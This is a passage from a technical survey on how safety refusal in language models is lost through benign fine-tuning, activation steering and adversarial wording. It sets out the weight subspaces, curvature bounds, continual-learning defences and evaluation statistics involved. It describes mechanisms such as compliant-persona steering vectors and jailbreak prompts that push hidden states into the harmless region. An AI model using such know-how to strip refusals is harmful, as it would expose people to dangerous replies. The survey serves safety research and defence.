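For each weight matrix, they took the difference and used singular value decomposition to rank its directions by how much of the change each one accounts for. The top k directions formed the candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate in the same way from base models that they had trained only on safe replies. If the k directions are the columns of U, then P = UUᵀ keeps the part of an update Δ that lies inside the subspace, and I − P removes it. The energy-kept ratio,

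‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

is the share of the update's squared length that lies inside.

There were two controls of the same size. One used k directions picked at random from the same difference matrix, and the other took its directions from a random matrix. They matter because any projection shrinks the update, which could reduce harm by itself.

They fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful exchanges. The energy-kept ratio rose steadily with the size of the subspace, at the same rate for the safety directions as for the random ones. Neither the mathematics updates nor the harmful updates were more concentrated in the supposed safety directions than in random ones. The table shows the results of keeping only the part of each update inside half of the directions, with directions from the random matrix as the control.

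| Model | Mathematics accuracy, before → after training | Safety half / random half kept | Harmfulness (1–5), before → after training | Safety half / random half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% / 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% → 72% | 65% / 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% → 81% | 76% / 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 / 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% → 36% | 25% / 22% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 / 3.34 |
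| Llama-2-7B | 20% → 30% | 26% / 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 / 2.15 |

The safety directions had more effect than random ones with the same energy, but they strengthened whatever the training taught, whether mathematics or harmful replies. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions in general. Their Llama-2 results are weak evidence of some link with safety in particular. The safety half preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 25% for the random half. For the gain in mathematics, the shares were 60% and 50%.

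They tested removal on mathematics data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. If the subspace held the harmful part of the update, removing it should have reduced harm faster than skill. Instead, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together in all five models. Removing the safety directions cost more accuracy than removing random ones, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate either way. (The tables for this experiment are labelled as showing the part kept, and their numbers behave that way, so the exact size of the effect is hard to read from them.)

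In the two Qwen models checked, neither a loss of general ability nor a rise in refusals of harmless questions explained the results. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model didn't separate harm from skill either, and a Llama model trained for safety with preference optimization gave similar results.

Some other subspace might still belong to safety alone. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates using a measure called Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO). For each update they kept the fewest directions that accounted for a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ directions kept,

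MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap score is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. Two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions in a d-dimensional space would score about max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, random subspaces with 100 and 200 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.05.

Safety training and harmful fine-tuning change refusal in opposite directions, so if refusal had its own subspace, these two updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but this pair did not overlap the most in any layer of any of the five models. In the main comparison, the mathematics and harmful updates were the most similar, which may be partly because both started from the same model and used the same training settings.

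Hidden states gave a similar result. Harmful prompts from two collections did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with mathematics problems. This is compatible with the evidence for refusal directions, because MSO compares the directions with the most energy, and a direction can control refusal while carrying little energy. Ponkshe and colleagues make a related distinction between directions that steer one fixed model and a stable subspace that encodes only safety.

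The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are strong evidence against using the difference between chat and base weights to identify safety directions. They are weaker evidence against methods that find directions from gradients or Fisher information, or that project at every training step, because Ponkshe and colleagues projected only finished updates.

### Why an orthogonal start may not last

Even with the right directions, an update that starts out orthogonal may not stay so. Springer and colleagues develop this objection mathematically. They first restate the random-update argument for safety in terms of loss. For a random update of length η to a model with n weights, the expected rise in the safety loss is

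η² · Tr(F) / 2n,

where F is the Fisher information for safety and Tr(F) is its total curvature over all directions. If the thousand sensitive directions in the earlier example each had a curvature of 100, a random update of length 1 would raise the loss by about 0.000006. An update of the same length along one of them would raise it by 50.

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the task loss, and that gradient changes as the weights move. Let g be the task gradient at the start and P the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

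- Low-rank sensitivity: each of the d directions has a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all other directions add up to at most ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the task gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: movement along the gradient turns it towards or against the sensitive directions, with ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ.

Here ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, and ∇g g is the rate at which the gradient changes for movement along g. Springer and colleagues assume gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Time t then corresponds roughly to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, the weights have moved by

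θ(t) − θ(0) = −t g + ½t² ∇g g + terms of order t³.

The t term is nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, but the t² term need not be. The drift, meaning the movement along those directions weighted by their curvature, therefore satisfies

drift ≥ ½γt² − εt − terms of order t³.

The safety loss rises by about half the square of the drift. If ε is zero, the increase is γ²t⁴/8, which is the quartic law. Doubling the early training time multiplies this bound by 16, so refusal could seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

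### How far the theorem reaches

Ignoring the t³ terms, the bound on drift is positive only after

t = 2ε/γ.

Before then, the theorem doesn't establish whether refusal is safe. A run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 reaches t = 0.05, so the bound would apply during that run only if γ were more than 40 times ε. The conversion from steps to t is rough because most fine-tuning uses optimizers that rescale the gradient. The proof in the appendix also multiplies ε by the square root of the largest curvature, a factor missing from the main statement. With a largest curvature of 100, that factor would make the bound take ten times as long to apply.

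Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, because calculating it for a language model takes too much compute. They call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable", but it follows only if the coupling is strong enough, and they do not show that the coupling is that strong in real models.

The proof of the quartic law has another gap. It approximates the safety loss with an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the error could cancel the entire bound. The law requires a period long enough for t⁴ to exceed the error but short enough for the approximations to hold, and the proof does not show that such a period exists.

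If the task gradient isn't initially orthogonal to the safety directions, the theorem isn't needed to explain the drift. Drift then grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t². Others have measured considerable overlap between improving on Alpaca and becoming less safe, which suggests that some benign fine-tuning fits this simpler case.

### Measured overlap and lost refusal

Springer and colleagues also tested parts of their account on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated F from the gradients on 100 safe replies, using a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few directions held most of the curvature. Some concentration was guaranteed, because 100 gradients can give at most 100 directions with nonzero curvature, but the curvature also fell sharply among the leading directions.

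They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and compressed the weight changes in the same way. If w is the compressed change to one matrix, its Overlap Score is

OS = wᵀFw,

which is large when the change lies along directions that safety is sensitive to. The table shows harmfulness on AdvBench, as scored from 1 to 5 by Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
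|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random GSM8K examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for harm | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
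| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score separated the openly harmful data and both kinds of bad advice from the benign datasets. It did not clearly separate the Alpaca examples chosen for harm, although they damaged Llama as much as the bad advice did. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would not be captured by an F measured before training.

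Overlap in directions has some predictive value, more than anyone has shown for overlap between sets of weights. But the score works best at distinguishing harmful data from benign data. Fine-tuning on the benign dataset GSM8K raised Qwen's harmfulness almost as much as the bad advice did, yet Springer and colleagues describe the overlap for benign datasets as substantially lower. The score also grows with the size of the update, quadrupling when every weight change doubles, so some of the separation may reflect how far the weights moved. Developers cannot use it to predict harm before fine-tuning, because calculating it requires the weight changes from a finished run. These experiments did not test the quartic law, because they did not measure the loss over time.

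### Projection at every step

Springer and colleagues' theorem describes training without any constraint, although they present it as exposing a flaw in projection defences. If a method removes the component in a fixed subspace from every step, the weights don't move within that subspace, however curved the task loss is. Refusal can then fail only because the directions it is sensitive to change during training, or because directions outside the chosen subspace also affect it.

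A model with two weights, a and b, shows how refusal can fail when the directions it is sensitive to change during training. Let the refusal loss be (b − a²)² and the task loss (a − 1)², with both weights starting at zero. At the start, refusal is sensitive only to b. The task gradient always points along a, so there is no curvature coupling, and a fixed projection that removes updates along b has nothing to remove. Training raises a to 1 while b stays at 0, which raises the refusal loss from 0 to 1.

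| a | Refusal loss, original direction protected | b, current direction protected | Refusal loss, current direction protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The refusal loss grows with the fourth power of a, although the weights never move in the direction that was sensitive at the start. Refusal is perfect wherever b = a². Along that curve, the sensitive direction is (−2a, 1), which turns as a grows. If a method removes each update's component along the current sensitive direction and takes very small steps, training follows the curve to (1, 1), where both losses are zero. Reaching that point requires movement along the originally sensitive direction, which preserves refusal here even though Springer and colleagues' bound treats it as damage.

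In an appendix, they consider directions that rotate, which subtracts ρt² from the bound. They state that the result holds if γ > ρ, but their formula requires γ > 2ρ. In the main text, they acknowledge that a projection might work if it continually tracked the sensitive directions.

Training can also do damage by moving far enough along directions outside the protected subspace. Moving 0.1 along a direction with a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, and moving 30 along directions with a curvature of only 0.001 raises it by 0.45. A projection that protects only the sharpest directions would allow the second move.

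The sensitivity of real models seems to change during training. Guo and colleagues measured sharpening near the output after benign fine-tuning. This doesn't prove that the sensitive directions rotated, but a subspace measured before fine-tuning could leave out directions that matter later.

Projecting the gradient before passing it to Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't guarantee an orthogonal update, because Adam rescales each weight's step separately. For example, the step (1, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 1), but if Adam halves the second entry, the step becomes (1, −0.5), which is not.

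### The parallel with forgetting

The same problem arises in continual learning, where a model learns one task after another and training on a new task often destroys skill at an old one. This effect is known as catastrophic forgetting, and many methods for preserving refusal resemble earlier methods for reducing it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights with high Fisher information for old tasks. Orthogonal gradient descent projects new gradients away from directions that old tasks depend on. O-LoRA gives each new task an adapter in a subspace orthogonal to those of earlier adapters.

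Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, compared several of these methods while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. Their own method finds the directions that hold 90% of the Fisher information for safety and removes most or all of each task gradient's component along them. After each subject, it measures the directions again and merges the new ones with the old. The safety score in the table combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias.

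| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

O-LoRA kept the tasks from interfering with one another but did little for safety, which was not one of the tasks it separated. SafeAnchor retained 93.2% of the original safety score while learning the tasks nearly as well as ordinary LoRA. It achieved this by combining projection with a penalty on changes in the model's outputs on safety examples, and by retraining the model on such examples if refusal fell too far. Its developers included the retraining because they expected changes in shared representations to keep affecting safety indirectly despite the projection.

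*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does the reverse, projecting safety gradients away from directions that general abilities depend on. The method recalculates those directions every few steps, but between recalculations they become outdated as the model changes. The paper claims only first-order protection.

Some overlap may be unavoidable, in which case a strict projection would also block useful learning. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, set a budget for drift instead of forbidding it. They look for the small update that improves the task most while keeping ½ΔᵀFΔ, the estimated change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of prompts, below a limit. When the limits on drift and on the size of the update both bind, the best update is proportional to

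−(F + αI)⁻¹ g,

where α depends on the two limits. A component along a direction with curvature c is divided by c + α. If α is 1, a direction with a curvature of 99 keeps one hundredth of its component, while a direction with no curvature keeps all of it.

Jung and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for a task gradient with large components along the most sensitive directions. Following such a gradient closely necessarily causes a lot of drift, so the developer has to give up some progress on the task at that step to limit it. They also show that if the measured drift in outputs is D, the average probability of an undesirable reply to prompts of the chosen kind can rise by at most √(D/2). To guarantee a rise of less than one percentage point, D has to stay below 0.0002.

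The method uses the ideal update to choose training examples, then fine-tunes on them in a single pass without revising the choice. In tests that included code and medical questions, this reduced unwanted changes while keeping task performance competitive. But the method calculates F and the gradients only at the starting weights, so it cannot adjust if the sensitive directions change during training.

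## Refusal failing with no change to the weights

A trained prefix erodes refusal without changing any of the original weights, but the prefix itself has to be trained. Refusal can also fail without any training, in which case there is no weight change to overlap with the safety set. This can happen when something else alters the hidden states, such as a vector that the operator adds while the model runs or unusual wording in the prompt.

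Most of the cases in this section involve no training, so no second objective could conflict with refusal. They can show that intact safety weights do not guarantee refusal, but not that training for usefulness and training for refusal work against each other.

### Activation steering

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at one or more layers:

h̃ = h + αv,

where v sets the direction of the push and α its strength. To find v, developers usually run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and average the differences between the hidden states. For example, the pairs might be the same questions with and without a request to reply in JSON, a format for structured data. Adding the average difference then makes the model more likely to write JSON without being asked.

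If the model refuses when w·h − b is above zero, adding αv to h changes that score by α(w·v). The developer chose v for its effect on formatting, but the averaging used to compute v doesn't ensure that w·v is zero.

Steering leaves the existing weights unchanged, but it has the same effect as adding new parameters. Adding the same αv to every token's hidden state is equivalent to adding a constant to the layer's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, a developer could store that constant as 4,096 new numbers, about one for every two million existing weights. These numbers would belong to neither S nor U, because they did not exist when the weights were ranked.

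### Steering for harmless purposes

Developers steer models for much the same reasons they fine-tune them. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. To stop the models refusing harmless requests, they built one vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of an answer. They built the other from 400 instructions to make the models produce JSON. Both worked, cutting refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma and raising the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama-2.

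Both vectors also raised the ASR on 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench in all three models. The first raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3, which is fairly expected for a vector that separates refusing from answering. The JSON vector resembles benign fine-tuning more closely because its purpose is unrelated to refusal. It raised Llama-2's ASR from 0 to 11.5%. That increase is of roughly the same order as the damage Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, although the prompts and judges differed.

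The JSON method adjusts its strength to each hidden state:

h̃ = h + (z̄ − u·h)u,

where u is the JSON direction at unit length and z̄ is the average projection on u for prompts that ask for JSON. After this step, every hidden state has the same projection, z̄. The method therefore moves harmful prompts along u and also erases any difference between harmful and harmless prompts in that direction. Either effect could weaken refusal.

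Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the next-token probabilities most over the first few tokens of the reply, where supplying a refusal phrase can restore refusal. In their two-dimensional map of the hidden states, about 60% of the harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under either vector. They made the map with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so that percentage may not hold in the model's original hidden states. Some of the damage may also come from the vector's length rather than its direction. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions weakened refusal, so a random vector of equal length would be a useful comparison.

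Other harmless vectors have more mixed effects. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards shorter replies. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose only from 2.4% to 4.6%. The average over those requests and six kinds of jailbreak rose from 24.5% to 32.5%, but the change ranged from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 26, depending on the jailbreak.

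In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards a range of personality traits and attitudes. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than 15 points. With simple jailbreaks, it raised the ASR by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering towards openness generally made the models less safe, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer.

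Side effects also vary with the steering method. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five methods to three models and measured what else changed. Successful steering against hallucination (stating things that are false or unsupported) usually had few side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, steering against answers that contradicted the supplied text left the model partly jailbroken, even when the method applied the vector only to selected prompts. The standard tests excluded any setting that changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions too much, and dropping this filter often more than doubled the side effects. Side effects therefore also depend on the strength of the intervention, as they do in fine-tuning.

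### How far the refusal direction explains the damage

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues found that one direction could control refusal in 13 open chat models. A natural explanation for the side effects is that harmless vectors happen to point partly against that direction.

The evidence from Li, Fastowski and colleagues supports this up to a point. For each vector, they measured its cosine with the refusal direction and how fast the ASR rose as they increased the steering strength. On requests with one simple jailbreak, the two measures correlated at between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR rose about 12.5 percentage points more per unit of strength for each 0.1 decrease in cosine. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relation. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model,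 but the pattern is strong and recurs in three model families.

They then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. This shrank the average change in ASR by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models, so the component accounts for only a small part of the damage, even though the cosine predicts it. Vectors that oppose the refusal direction may also oppose other directions that refusal depends on, or later layers may convert the rest of the vector into something that opposes the refusal direction.

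This fits the cones of refusal directions described in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* adds that safety refusals form a different group from refusals given because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. It also reports that several components of refusal remain after one direction is removed. Protecting one direction is therefore not enough to protect refusal.

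Steering a model along a vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction can still sharply reduce refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona with a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18. The share of 313 harmful prompts that the model refused fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The model complied with 42% and gave degenerate replies, such as incoherent text, to the other 56%, so the steering damaged more than refusal. Zhong and Li argue that the two directions are too close to perpendicular for one simply to cancel the other. But the cosine's magnitude is more than ten times the chance level in this model, and strong steering along such a vector can still move a hidden state a long way against the refusal direction.

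They report that removing the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it brought refusals back to 96.8%, but this mostly undid the steering. Removing it two layers later, a more informative test, restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested more directly whether overlap predicts side effects. They sorted harmful requests into five categories, such as copyright and deception, and estimated a two-dimensional subspace of hidden states for each. To score how much two subspaces overlapped, they used the same formula as Mode Subspace Overlap, which gives 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. They removed one category's subspace while the model ran and measured how the balance between refusing and complying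 shifted for every category.

In Llama-3-8B, removing a subspace shifted the log-probability gap between the two answers by 4.06 on average for its own category and by 3.71 for the others. Removing random subspaces shifted it by 0.013. The size of these effects was hard to predict from overlap, since some pairs with little overlap affected each other strongly and some with high overlap hardly did. Within a pair, the effect could also be much larger one way than the other. Effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace lay close to the directions that tracked the model's final decision.

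The comparison is flawed because Sharma and colleagues calculated overlap after taking out the directions most closely tied to the decision, but the subspaces they removed from the running model still contained those directions. Two categories could therefore score low on overlap and still share the directions that determined the answer. This weakens the claim that separate subspaces interact, but it also shows that a low overlap score can leave out the directions that matter.

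### Harmful prompts with harmless-looking hidden states

Adversarial inputs are harmful requests worded so that the model's own layers produce hidden states like those of harmless requests. The later weights then process these states as they would any others in that region. The operator adds nothing to the hidden states, so adversarial inputs avoid the objection that steering is artificial because it may put a model into states that no ordinary text would produce.

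In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training creates the safety regions. They used a small transformer trained on artificial data, and compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. Safety training made small changes to the MLP weights that separated the hidden states of safe and unsafe inputs into clusters. The hidden states of adversarial inputs were closer to the safe cluster, and the model treated those inputs as safe. The safety weights were unchanged, but training had fitted them to separate inputs that looked different from the adversarial ones.

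*AlphaSteer* (2025) gives the example of one jailbreak prompt whose hidden state lay at the boundary between the harmless and harmful clusters. The model answered the prompt, but pushing the hidden state away from the harmless cluster made the model refuse. The weights were the same in both cases.

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can also make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tried five methods and included harmful requests paired with refusals in the data, so that the vectors would preserve proper refusals. This mostly worked for plain harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 97% of them before steering, and the effect of the five methods ranged from a 1-point rise to a 10-point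 drop. When the same kinds of requests included jailbreaks, it gave safe replies to 55% before steering, and the methods lowered that by 19 to 30 points. In the other three models, the drop was 5 to 18 points.

A threshold explains the pattern. In the table, a model refuses when its score is above zero, and steering lowers every score by 1.

| Prompt | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
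| Ordinary harmless question | −3 | −4 | Answers both times |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 0.4 | −0.6 | Refuses, then answers |
| Plain harmful request | 2 | 1 | Refuses both times |
| Harmful request in adversarial wording | 0.5 | −0.5 | Refuses, then answers |

The vector works as intended in the second row, and the third row suggests that refusal is intact. Only the last row shows the loss of refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, Goyal and Daumé found that the hidden states of harmful requests with jailbreaks did lie much closer to those of harmless requests. A shift caused by fine-tuning would work in the same way, so a test that uses only plain harmful requests can also miss refusal lost through fine-tuning.

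### Taking the damage out of the vector

Steering can keep its intended effect without weakening refusal. Li and Kasneci looked for a direction that they could remove from a steering vector to restore refusal while preserving that effect. They learned a new direction for each vector instead of using the known refusal direction. The training favoured refusal of harmful prompts, but replies to prompts about the steered trait had to stay close to those under the original vector, and refusals of harmless prompts were not to increase. After removing the learned direction, they scaled the vector back to its original length.

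The table shows the ASR, averaged over plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, for three traits: willingness to accept correction, power-seeking, and confidence in the model's own abilities with text. The last column covers steering both towards and away from each trait.

| Model | ASR unsteered | ASR steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Steering effect kept |
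|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little, as before. Removing the learned direction brought the ASR close to its unsteered level or below it. The vectors mostly kept their effect, though only about 75% of it remained when Qwen2.5-14B was steered towards the traits. The vector for shorter replies kept its full effect, while the average ASR fell to about 12%, half its unsteered level. Refusals of harmless prompts changed little, although Llama's refusal rate on the borderline ones was up to four percentage points higher than under the original vectors.

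Li and Kasneci describe this as removing a separable component that harms safety. That cannot be the whole explanation for the Qwen models. Removing a harmful component should only return the ASR to its unsteered level, but the ASR fell below that level, so the remaining vector must itself encourage refusal. Removing a direction can have this effect. Suppose the first coordinate promotes refusal, the second shortens replies, and the steering vector is (−0.2, 1). Removing its component along (0.8, −0.6) leaves about (0.41, 0.54), which becomes about (0.61, 0.82) when rescaled to the original length. The new vector keeps 82% of the push towards shorter replies, but it now promotes refusal instead of reducing it.

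Either way, a vector exists that produces nearly all of the intended steering effect without weakening refusal, so the original damage was avoidable interference. Li and Kasneci did find a trade-off when they tried to raise refusal above the unsteered model's level. For power-seeking in Qwen2.5-14B, the strictest limit kept 93% of the steering effect and put the ASR 2.7 points below the unsteered level. Loosening the limit lowered the ASR by only another 1.3 points and reduced the share of the effect kept to 40%.

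The learned directions for different traits were related but not identical, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. Removing the average of three of these directions from the vector for a fourth trait, flattering agreement with the user, reduced the rise in Qwen2.5-7B's ASR from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A developer therefore could not rely on removing one fixed direction to make every vector safe.

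### Steered and trained shifts

Steering is a useful model of fine-tuning only if the two move hidden states in similar ways. One similarity is that both can push states along refusal directions far more than expected by chance. In the stress test with *RefusalGuard*, harmful training without a penalty did so at about 15 times the chance level, compared with about 11 times for the persona vector in Llama. The first figure covers four directions and the second only one, and neither comes from a harmless task.

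Simple steering and benign fine-tuning shift hidden states differently. Steering adds the same αv to every hidden state, which moves the harmful and harmless averages equally, so the refusal direction at the steered layer does not rotate, even if the model stops refusing. Du and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning does rotate it. Fine-tuning changes many layers at once and can move each prompt's hidden state differently.

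Sizes are harder to compare because steering strength is usually a multiple of the vector in use, and one unit of a JSON vector may not be as long as one unit of a persona vector or the shift from an epoch of training. A direct comparison would be to measure how benign fine-tuning moves the hidden states of harmful prompts at one layer, average those shifts, and add the average to the original model at that layer as a steering vector. If refusal fell about as far as it had after fine-tuning, a constant shift at that layer would be enough to reproduce the loss. If it fell much less, the loss would depend on what steering leaves out, such as shifts that vary by prompt or changes to the weights of later layers.

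## What evidence could show that two objectives do not conflict

A single benign training run that breaks refusal is enough to show interference. A run that leaves refusal intact is much weaker evidence against it, because other data, longer training or different test prompts might give another result. A trade-off is disproved by one model that does as well on both objectives as separate models do on each. Failed attempts to train such a model don't prove a trade-off, however many there are, because a better training method might still succeed.

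Each meaning of "conflict" therefore needs its own test, and none of the tests involves counting shared weights.

| Claim | What to measure | Supporting result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Refusal of harmful and harmless prompts, and task scores, before and after task training | No meaningful loss across data sizes, seeds and judges | Untested prompts or longer training |
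| No gradient conflict | Inner product of the two gradients throughout training | It never falls below zero | Large steps can still do harm through curvature |
| No trade-off | One model's scores on both objectives, against the best separate models | It matches both | The tests may miss something it lost |

### Measuring interference

A test for interference has to cover several amounts of training data. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, Llama lost refusals after 5,000 Alpaca examples but not after 100, so a test that stopped at 100 would have found no harm. The random seed also matters, since changing it moved one of Fraser and colleagues' results by nine points. Testing at several points in each run helps too, because harmfulness rose or stayed level as training continued in Fraser and colleagues' study, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues often saw safety recover.

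The choice of judge can affect the measured rate of harmful replies as much as the training does. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 replies to adversarial prompts, of which human labellers had marked 48 as harmful. The evaluators' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. They disagreed on only 112 replies, but those included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. One judge scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as Qi and colleagues did, gave 1.3%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions to the same judge model changed the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning therefore needs the same judge and instructions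 both times, and preferably a second judge as a check.

A single reply per prompt is also weak evidence, because models generate text partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging prompts by a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of them.

### What no failures in 200 prompts can show

Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses all 200 harmful prompts in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent draws from some larger population, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

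(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/200 = 1.5%.

A model that answers 1.5% of such requests would pass this test about one time in twenty. If it received a million of them, it would answer about 15,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The 1.5% is a one-sided limit. The exact two-sided interval in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) has an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 1.8% for 200 prompts. Ordinary error bars are not useful here because they have zero width when every result is the same. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which still have some width in that case.

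The true failure rate could be higher still if the judge misses harmful replies. In the comparison of eight evaluators, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful replies. If it missed the same share in this test, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.7%, even with 200 apparent refusals.

Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a language model, we can ask how thoroughly the judge checked the responses, how many prompts were tested and how much fine-tuning the model received.

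The upper limit on the failure rate also applies only to prompts like those tested. A version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data answered none of 100 plain AdvBench requests, which puts its failure rate on such requests below about 3%. But *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* found that the same model answered 28.8% of harmful medical requests.

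### Replaying safety data between tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured refusal of harmful prompts, refusal of harmless prompts and task skill in the same models in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (October 2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code completion, German news summarization and science questions, one task after another. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six task orders.

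To protect refusal, they mixed the same 500 safety examples into every task, a technique called replay. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that resembled a jailbreak with a helpful answer. The examples can influence training in two ways, which appear as separate terms in the loss:

loss = task loss + β·(loss on the supplied replies) + α·(squared difference from the original model's token scores).

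The β term trains the model to imitate the supplied replies. The α term (distillation) trains it to score tokens in those examples as the original model did. Switching each term on or off gives a two-by-two design. The table shows averages over three task orders. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard are sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The cosine measures how closely each model's refusal direction matches the original model's.

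| Model and replay | ASR on HarmBench | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OR-Bench-hard | Cosine with original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 1 |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.74 |
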